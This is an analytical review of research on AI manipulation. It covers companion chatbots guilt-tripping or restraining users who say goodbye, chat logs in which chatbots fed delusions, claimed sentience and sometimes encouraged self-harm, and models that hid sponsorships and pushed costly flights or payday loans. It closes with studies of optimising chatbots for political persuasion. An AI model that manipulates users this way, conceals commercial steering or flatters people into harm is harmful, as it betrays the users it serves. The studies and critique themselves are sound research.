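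Most of this evidence consists of single examples, but for one tactic researchers have measured both how often apps use it and how it affects people.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, just as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes this moment as an opening for manipulation. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues found that about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye explicitly, depending on the data set, and that more than half did after long conversations on some apps. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave while the app still has time to send one more message.

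The team audited six companion apps in 2025 and collected each app's replies to 200 farewells. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated a user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
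|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a new selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

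PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, used none.

Five companion apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of farewells (374 of 1,000), usually summarized as 37%. That figure excludes a sixth app, Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31.2% of 1,200 replies. About 8% of all replies from the five apps implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. Joshi and colleagues write that 21% of the responses did so, but that is the share among manipulative replies.

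These rates only cover replies to a goodbye, and most people leave without saying goodbye. If 11% to 20% of departures include a goodbye and 37.4% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then roughly 4% to 7% of all departures get one. Someone who uses such an app once a day would get one or two of these replies a month.

The audit can't show why the chatbots give these replies. Companies may have instructed them to hold on to users, or training on engagement may have favoured clingy replies. Some replies may also be ordinary fiction, since on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. A possessive vampire who grabs the user's arm, for example, may be in character. Fiction is a more plausible explanation for physical restraint than for replies like "You're leaving already?", which were the most common type and need no dramatic role.

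### Do the tactics work?

The team then tested five of the six tactics on people, leaving out the one in which the chatbot ignores the user's goodbye. The Harvard Gazette therefore wrongly reports that all six kept users on the platform longer. The researchers originally described four experiments, but one was the audit, and people took part in the other three.

In the first of these, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A message on the screen then told them that the required time was over and instructed them to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the conversation, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

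The table shows the average time and number of messages after the farewell. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
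| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The widely quoted figure of "up to 14x" refers to the number of messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It appears to be the increase relative to the neutral condition:

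$$\frac{3.60 - 0.23}{0.23} \approx 14.7$$

People sent almost 16 times as many messages after the most effective tactic as after a neutral goodbye, and about four to seven times as many after the other four tactics. These ratios are large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added fewer than four messages and about 82 seconds to the conversation.

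The wording probably explains some of that increase, since "I want to say one more thing" prompts a reply, while the neutral message ("Goodbye and take care") closes the conversation. The participants also said goodbye because the study told them to, so some may have been happy to go on. But the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43% the participant replied politely (one offered to come back after eight that evening), sometimes even after the chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm.

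To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them afterwards how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. They then used mediation analysis to test whether a tactic raised a particular feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words for all five tactics but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

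The finding on enjoyment matters most for the question of exploitation, because the longer conversations might have benefited people if they had stayed for fun. But the evidence for this finding is weaker than for the effect on how long people stayed, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, which participants had to recall after chatting.

In the second experiment, 1,160 adults chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before receiving a neutral or fear-of-missing-out reply. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked about equally well after both, so the tactic does not seem to require a relationship built up over time. However, a 10-minute difference is too short to show how a year of nightly conversations would change the effect, and guilt in particular may work only on users who are attached to the chatbot. The Harvard Gazette mentions an earlier study in which De Freitas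 found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. The experiments provide little evidence about how a plea not to leave affects these users.

The third experiment measured risks to the company. In it, 1,137 adults read a short exchange on a fictional app called Companiona. After a reply that used restraint or emotional neglect, they were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. They also considered the company more liable and more deserving of a lawsuit. Pressure to respond raised only the intentions to leave and to warn others, and premature exit raised only perceived liability. Fear of missing out did not significantly raise any of these measures.

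The curiosity hook was the most effective tactic and also did the company the least harm. When asked, people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did not put them off the app. A company that tested different farewells and kept those that lengthened conversations without driving users away would end up with this one. De Freitas told the Gazette that companies should consider dropping these tactics or using only some of them. But a switch from blatant to subtle tactics might be worse for users. He made much the same point to Karpas, calling the tactics that people don't notice particularly pernicious.

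De Freitas has since reported that people become less inclined to let curiosity keep them in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. If that holds up outside the laboratory, teaching people to recognise the tactic could weaken its effect. Reminding them that the companion is a machine would not have the same effect, because they can know that and still want to hear the one more thing it has to say.

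### The chat logs of people who came to harm

Some users have had breakdowns after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, far longer than the minute or two after a goodbye. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 19 such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of whom they found through a support group, and from some whose stories had been in the news. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Typical themes were a revolutionary but nonsensical theory, such as one for travelling faster than light, and the belief that the chatbot had become conscious.

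Moore and colleagues defined 28 features a message might have, such as a declaration of love or a claim to be sentient, and had a language model label all the messages. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, but the signs included summarizing what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots also attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is harder to defend.

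To see which messages came before longer conversations, the researchers predicted how many messages were still to come after each one. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log N = a + b\,x + c\,p$$

Here $N$ is the number of remaining messages, $x$ is 1 if the current message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is how far through the conversation the message comes. When the feature is present, the remaining conversation is $e^{b}$ times as long, so $b = 0.69$ means about twice as long.

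After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues write "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer. Exaggerated claims about the chatbot's abilities and about the user's importance also preceded longer conversations.

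Declarations of love may well keep people talking, but these logs aren't enough to establish that. Someone who has set aside an evening for romantic role-play will have a long, affectionate conversation whether or not the affection prolongs it. Users also often brought up romance themselves. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. The chatbot was at least partly following the user's lead, although by responding in kind it may have drawn them further in.

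Another problem is that every participant had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues dropped logs that showed no signs of delusion. Many thousands of other people may have received equally affectionate messages, closed the app after ten minutes and come to no harm. Without their logs, nobody can tell whether such messages are more common among people who are harmed. Because the study had only 19 participants, a few who wrote a great deal could also have shaped the results.

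The logs are better evidence of how chatbots can affect someone who keeps talking. The researchers found and hand-checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has said, even friendly features that prolong conversations could add to this danger.

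### Does heavy use make people unhappy?

In the 2025 trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users fared worst, but this may be because unhappy people turn to chatbots more. Suppose that 100 of an app's 1,000 users are lonely, and that the app has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others become heavy users, about 36% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with about 6% of the rest.

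| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Light users | 50 | 810 | 6% |

Suppose heavy users of an app are six times as likely as light users to be lonely, although the app has harmed nobody. If the app then cures 10 of the 50 lonely heavy users of their loneliness, the share of heavy users who are lonely falls only to 29%, still about five times the share among light users. Comparing heavy users with light users can therefore make a helpful app look harmful.

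The OpenAI trial has this problem even though it was randomised. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants largely decided how much to use it. Joshi and colleagues cite the trial as showing that extensive interaction can increase loneliness, but a comparison of heavy and light users can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

Some studies have also found benefits. Karpas reports that De Freitas and his colleagues began studying farewells after finding that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell more among those who used a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and a purpose-built therapy program may have little in common with a companion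 app that rewards daily log-ins. Still, these results count against the idea that talking to a chatbot is harmful in itself.

A companion chatbot could help someone in the short run and harm them in the long run. An evening with it may make them feel better but leave them with less time or appetite for seeing friends, so that a year later they are lonelier and use it more. Both explanations would then be partly right. This feedback loop seems quite plausible for people who are already isolated, but no study described here has followed users for long enough to confirm it.

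Cutting use abruptly can also be unkind. 404 Media reports that when Replika made its companions less romantic in 2023, some users who had become attached to them went through mental health crises. Their distress shows how attached they were, but not whether they would have been better off never becoming attached.

A provider could settle much of the question with a fairly simple experiment. It could remove the manipulative farewells for a random half of its users and, some months later, compare both how much the two groups use the app and how they are doing. Let $U$ be average weekly hours and $W$ an average score for well-being. If the farewells affect well-being only by prolonging use, the effect of each extra hour is

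$$\frac{W_{\text{with}} - W_{\text{without}}}{U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose that people who still get the farewells use the app for 6 hours a week and score 50 for well-being, while the others use it for 5 hours and score 51. If the farewells affect well-being only by keeping people on the app longer, each extra hour lowers it by one point. That assumption is doubtful, since being told that they are abandoning a friend may hurt users however long they stay. But researchers could still tell from the difference in $W$ alone whether the farewells leave users worse off.

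Teenagers would be the most important group to include in further experiments, and the hardest to study ethically. The farewell experiments tested only adults, but a survey that Moore and colleagues cite found that 52% of American teenagers regularly use AI for companionship.

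## How paid promotion steers recommendations

The effect of paid promotion on a chatbot's user depends on where the promotion appears. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy, and a shoe company has paid for influence. The provider can show the company's ad beside an unchanged answer. It can recommend the company's shoe first but describe every shoe neutrally. Or it can instruct the model to argue for that shoe. Discussions of "ads in chatbots" often fail to distinguish between these practices. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows ads only beside the answer, whereas the most alarming experimental results come from models instructed to sell.

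### Ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI products

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are shown to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in late August that ads were available in more than 40 countries and bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

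Advertisers compete for each ad space in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a standard version, each bid is multiplied by a score for how well the ad fits the conversation, so the highest bid doesn't always win, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a user asks for dinner recipes, a meal-kit company bids $2 per click with a relevance score of 0.9, and a car maker bids $3 with a score of 0.3. The meal-kit company wins by 1.8 to 0.9 and pays $1 per click, since $1 × 0.9 would match the car maker's 0.9. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to work out what the user wants over several messages and to run the auction.

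OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also promises to label ads, to keep them visually separate from the answer, and to withhold users' conversations from advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI's own system still uses the conversation to choose the ad, along with past chats if the user's settings allow it.

OpenAI has already loosened some of its advertising rules. In February, it kept ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. By August, it accepted some ads for health and financial products, and it had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Accepting ads for health products is a step towards showing them beside questions about illness, though it does not mean that OpenAI does so. In October,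 OpenAI announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). It has also said that it will look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Native ads usually resemble the material around them, so this plan could make it harder to maintain the separation that OpenAI promises.

Google sells ads that can appear above, below or, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. An ad inside a summary is presumably harder to tell from the answer than one below it, even if it is labeled. In January 2026, however, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026).

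How often a ChatGPT user sees an ad depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* describes an early test of 500 questions in the mobile app, in which about one in five new conversations triggered an ad. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reports that by September, in data on American desktop users, ads appeared in 47% of conversations about video games. Neither figure is an average for all conversations, and most people don't use chatbots mainly to ask about games.

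In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss a larger audit they ran with Ro Encarnación. They created 91 accounts posing as users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, these accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is about three ads per 100 conversations, far fewer than in the other two data sets, presumably because the questions, accounts and dates differed.

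Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. If that ratio is constant, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $20,000 higher has odds about a third lower, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. The auditors found no significant link with race, although they had too few accounts to rule one out.

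The audit can't explain the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated users may have had different kinds of conversations. The audit also doesn't show that anyone was exploited, because an ad for dog food does little harm to a person who ignores it. The gap is probably wider among real users, because people with more money can more easily pay for a plan without ads.

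The auditors found that the ads stood clearly apart from ChatGPT's answers, which supports OpenAI's promise about layout. The promise that ads don't influence the answers is much harder to check. An outsider would have to ask the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. Small differences would be easy to miss because the model's wording varies even when the question is the same.

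### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues compared all three kinds of promotion in nearly the same setting. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The books cost $7.40 on average, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

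One group used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books to the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In the first of these, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described all books neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In the third, it had the same instructions, but people received a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, it had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

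| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | about −5 points |
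| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, and placing sponsored books at the top of the search page had no detectable effect compared with that rate. The widely quoted near-tripling from the search page to the persuading chatbot therefore compares the chatbot with an ineffective form of advertising. Comparing the neutral and persuading chatbots is more informative because they differed only in their instructions. The instructions mattered far more than the conversational format. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points, while switching from the search page to the neutral chatbot raised it by only 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

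The persuading chatbots praised the sponsored books and criticized the others. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book, and attached caveats and warnings to rival books far more often. Outright false claims were rare. In the researchers' statistical analysis, caveats about rival books were the strongest predictor of a user choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives and then by tailoring the pitch to the user. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this analysis can't establish that the caveats caused the choices. But it suggests that a user who watches only for gushing praise will miss much of the steering.

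Few participants noticed the promotion. To measure detection, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured certain books and, if so, which ones. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and they identified the promoted books with 80.1% accuracy, which gives the 17.9% in the table. Most people who missed the promotion therefore did so because they never suspected bias. When the chatbot was told to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% reported any bias.

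### What it means that people kept their books

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study, named the sponsored books and let everyone choose again.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those steered by a chatbot valued their books as much as the others did, and most of those who had kept a book still kept it after learning the truth. But only about a third of participants had kept their book in the first place. The rest had preferred a dollar, though the book was worth several. Learning the truth lowered the share who kept their book from roughly 35% by five percentage points, which is equivalent to about one in seven of them changing their minds.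 On the search page, the equivalent figure is about one in thirty.

The equal keep rates are evidence against the idea that participants had just given in to a pushy chatbot. If they had, they should have been more willing to take the money. But the result has at least two explanations. Steering may have done people little harm, because every book came from a list that matched their request and the sponsored one was as good as any other. Or the chatbot's praise may have raised people's expectations of a book they would not enjoy. The fact that they kept the book a few minutes later is weak evidence against this, since the praise was still fresh. A better test would be whether they read the book and liked it. Chatbot users enjoyed the shopping more than the search group did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to read it.

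The experiment may overstate or understate the effect of real advertising. People might argue back harder over a mortgage or a laptop than over a free e-book, where little is at stake. But a real advertiser would match products to people instead of sponsoring books at random, and would have more than one short conversation to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues raise both possibilities, but the experiment can't show which matters more.

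The experiment also can't show how often this kind of promotion happens, because the researchers told the chatbots to push sponsored books. OpenAI's stated policy rules this out in ChatGPT, but a shop that builds its own assistant on a rented model could still do it. The 61.2% figure is best read as an estimate of what a current assistant can achieve when its operator wants to sell and the customer has little to lose.

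### Do "Sponsored" labels help?

The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result does not establish that labels don't work, although it has become the main evidence for that claim. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1 point. The study was large enough to detect effects of around 10 points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The two groups also took part in separate waves, in January and February 2026, which makes them slightly less comparable than groups drawn at the same time. The experiment does show fairly clearly that labels did not bring the rate anywhere near the neutral chatbot's 26.8%.

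Participants spotted promoted books with only 35.1% accuracy, even though the screen named them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. This is plausible because a label shows that a book's promotion is paid for, but doesn't show that the chatbot found fault with the other four books because of the sponsorship. Some of the models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

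People do object once they understand that a chatbot's advice was slanted. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of ads woven into chatbot answers, participants who learned about the ads found them manipulative and trusted the chatbot less. Salvi and colleagues' participants similarly changed their minds after the full explanation, about as much with labels as without them. Explaining how the advice was slanted may therefore do more than labeling it, but participants in both studies got the explanation after the advice.

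We can infer little from this about the labels ChatGPT uses now. Those labels mark a separate ad below the answer, and OpenAI has promised that ads won't influence the answer itself. If it keeps that promise, a reader can discount the ad without having to work out which parts of the advice to distrust.

### When the sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so the experiment shows little about what models do when the sponsored product is a bad deal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, using 23 models and simulated customers. They started from linguists' rules of cooperative conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear and to say no more than is needed. Promoting a sponsor's product can lead a model to break each of these rules. The model might recommend a product that costs more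 but is no better, bring up a sponsored product after the user has chosen another, describe the sponsored product too favourably, or leave out its price or the fact that it is sponsored. It might also send the user to a paid service for something the model could do itself, or promote a product that is likely to harm the user.

In the main test, each model acted as an assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with some airlines. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and had two options with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700. Most models usually recommended the sponsored flight. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

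On average, the models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers whose job and circumstances suggested they were wealthy, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to poorer customers, Claude 4.5 Opus did so 27% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 80% of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, they recommended it to richer customers an average of 17.5 percentage points more often. For poorer customers the rate fell by 9 points, which is within the margin of error.

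To separate concern for the user from concern for the sponsor, Wu and colleagues varied both the customer's wealth and the site's commission. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{sponsored}}}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_{\text{sponsored}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the price of each flight, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\alpha$ is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are its sensitivity to the user's loss and the company's gain, respectively. If the sponsored flight costs $750 more, the fraction is −0.75 for someone with $1,000 and −0.015 for someone with $50,000. The formula therefore gives the same $750 loss one-fiftieth the weight for the richer customer, which may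 describe the models' behavior well but doesn't justify it.

Most models had a high baseline rate of recommending the sponsored flight and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded inconsistently to the commission. This suggests that they weren't maximising the site's revenue. Instead, sponsorship seems to have led them to favour certain airlines until the cost to the customer was obvious, and some continued even then. On average, the models still recommended the more expensive flight 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

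Wu and colleagues then had customers ask to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models never gave false facts about either flight, but they often mentioned the sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. In two further tests, the customer asked for help with a maths problem that the model could easily solve, or for advice about serious money trouble. The model had instructions to promote study services or payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when "necessary for the user's benefit".

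| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Then hid the sponsorship | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 35–38% | 47% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93–94% | 81–84% | 0% | over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 65–74% | 39% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–69% | 100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover poorer and richer customers, and the flight results are for models that reasoned before answering. Wu and colleagues' figures for how often Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight are 56% and 69% in a table, but 28% and 50% in the text.

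No model in the table behaved well on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the payday lenders and never described the sponsored flight as better than the one the customer wanted, but it didn't disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned that flight. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service but often promoted the lenders. All the models tested on maths solved the problem, so none withheld help to send the user to a sponsor. Because the models concealed sponsorships at high rates, a provider can't rely on a model to disclose them in its replies and would have to label them through the interface.

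A system prompt that tells a model to put the customer first can reduce recommendations of sponsored options, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Jiang and colleagues included more recent models in their test of hidden sales goals and found that GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in very few replies. Wu and colleagues also used simulated customers, so their study measures what models recommend, not what people buy. The experiment with books shows that such recommendations can change real choices, at least small ones.

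### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' tests on ten models whose weights are publicly available and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. As in the original tests, all ten open models favoured the sponsor more when the customer was richer.

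Maier and colleagues then added one short request to the customer's message and tried four versions.

| The customer's added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
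| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request is at most thirty tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), and it reduced recommendations of the sponsored flight far more than rewriting the system prompt did. GPT-4o still recommended that flight 26% of the time when the system prompt included an instruction to serve only the customer, compared with 0% when the customer asked for the table.

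The paper's title overstates the table's effect, however. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone brought the open models down to 2.4%. Maier and colleagues didn't test a request for a table alone. Their result shows that a user who states a clear rule for choosing can override a vague preference for a sponsor. But "cheapest" is a good rule only when the options are otherwise alike. Someone choosing a therapist or a laptop has to weigh more than one factor, and a model that favours a sponsor could slant the table's entries for quality or comfort.

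A table also can't show options that are missing from the list it is built from. This test gave the model both flights. If a shopping site returns only sponsored products, or leaves out the cheapest rival, the table will compare a biased selection. Users also have to think of asking for a table, which is unlikely when fewer than a quarter of people notice that a chatbot is steering them. Showing the table by default would help more people, but the provider would have to decide to do that.

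The measurements are somewhat fragile. Both studies used a language model to classify at least some of the replies, and Maier and colleagues found that changing this judge moved the rate of sponsored recommendations on the same replies from 47% to 71%. With the table request, the rate stayed between 1.0% and 1.9% whichever judge was used. Maier and colleagues also compare their baseline of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 with the 0.86 in Wu and colleagues' original study, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. Wu and colleagues' baselines appear to be probabilities already, since they give 0 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which in log-odds would mean a probability of 50%.

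Maier and colleagues expect the defence to fail for payday loans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 conversations with a customer in financial distress, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Some of these mentions may have been warnings, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "payday loan" and counted every match. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that the overcount was below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

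The paper argues that someone who needs money at once can't compare offers, so neither a clever request nor a price-comparison site will help. It doesn't test this claim, and a table of interest rates might well put some borrowers off. But the request it did test would suit this situation poorly, because at best it would lead the borrower to the cheapest of three payday lenders. The borrower needs the assistant to say that none of the three is a good idea and to suggest other places to look for help. Claude 4.5 Opus's near-zero rate of promoting the lenders shows that a model can refuse to do so even when its system prompt tells it to.

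## How strongly an AI can persuade in a political conversation

A chatbot that can talk people into a sponsored book may also be able to talk them into a political view. Since 2024, researchers have tested this in experiments with more than 110,000 participants in total, mostly with the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that has instructions to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A comparison group answers the same questions without the persuasive conversation. The effect is

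$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{chatbot}} - \bar{y}_{\text{comparison}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a group's average rating at the end. Suppose both groups start at 40, and the chatbot group ends at 50 and the comparison group at 41. The effect is then 9 points, not 10, because ratings rose by a point even without persuasion. This average doesn't show whether everyone moved by 9 points or a third of people moved by 27.

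*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. People who already agree have less room to move, so a study that reports only on opponents will show larger effects. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Some of that gain may come from conversations containing more argument. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift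 of 9 points would have shrunk to 3 or 4.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, its post-training, what it knew about the user and how it was supposed to argue.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
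| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, size made no clear difference. The late March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be much larger. OpenAI probably went back to this version when it withdrew the sycophantic April update. The experiments can't show whether the model's tendency to please users made it more persuasive.

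A developer can optimise a model for persuasion much as it would for approval, by scoring replies on how far they change users' opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict this change and used it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The increase is probably the source of the paper's headline figure that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers, so safeguards at the big providers would not stop it.

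Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Some versions of the chatbot were given the user's starting opinion and reasons, and others also used details such as age, education and party. None of these methods added more than one point. But a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the user writes, so the experiments measured only the additional effect of a profile. They also measured average changes in political opinion, and a profile might still help someone find the few people who are easiest to exploit.

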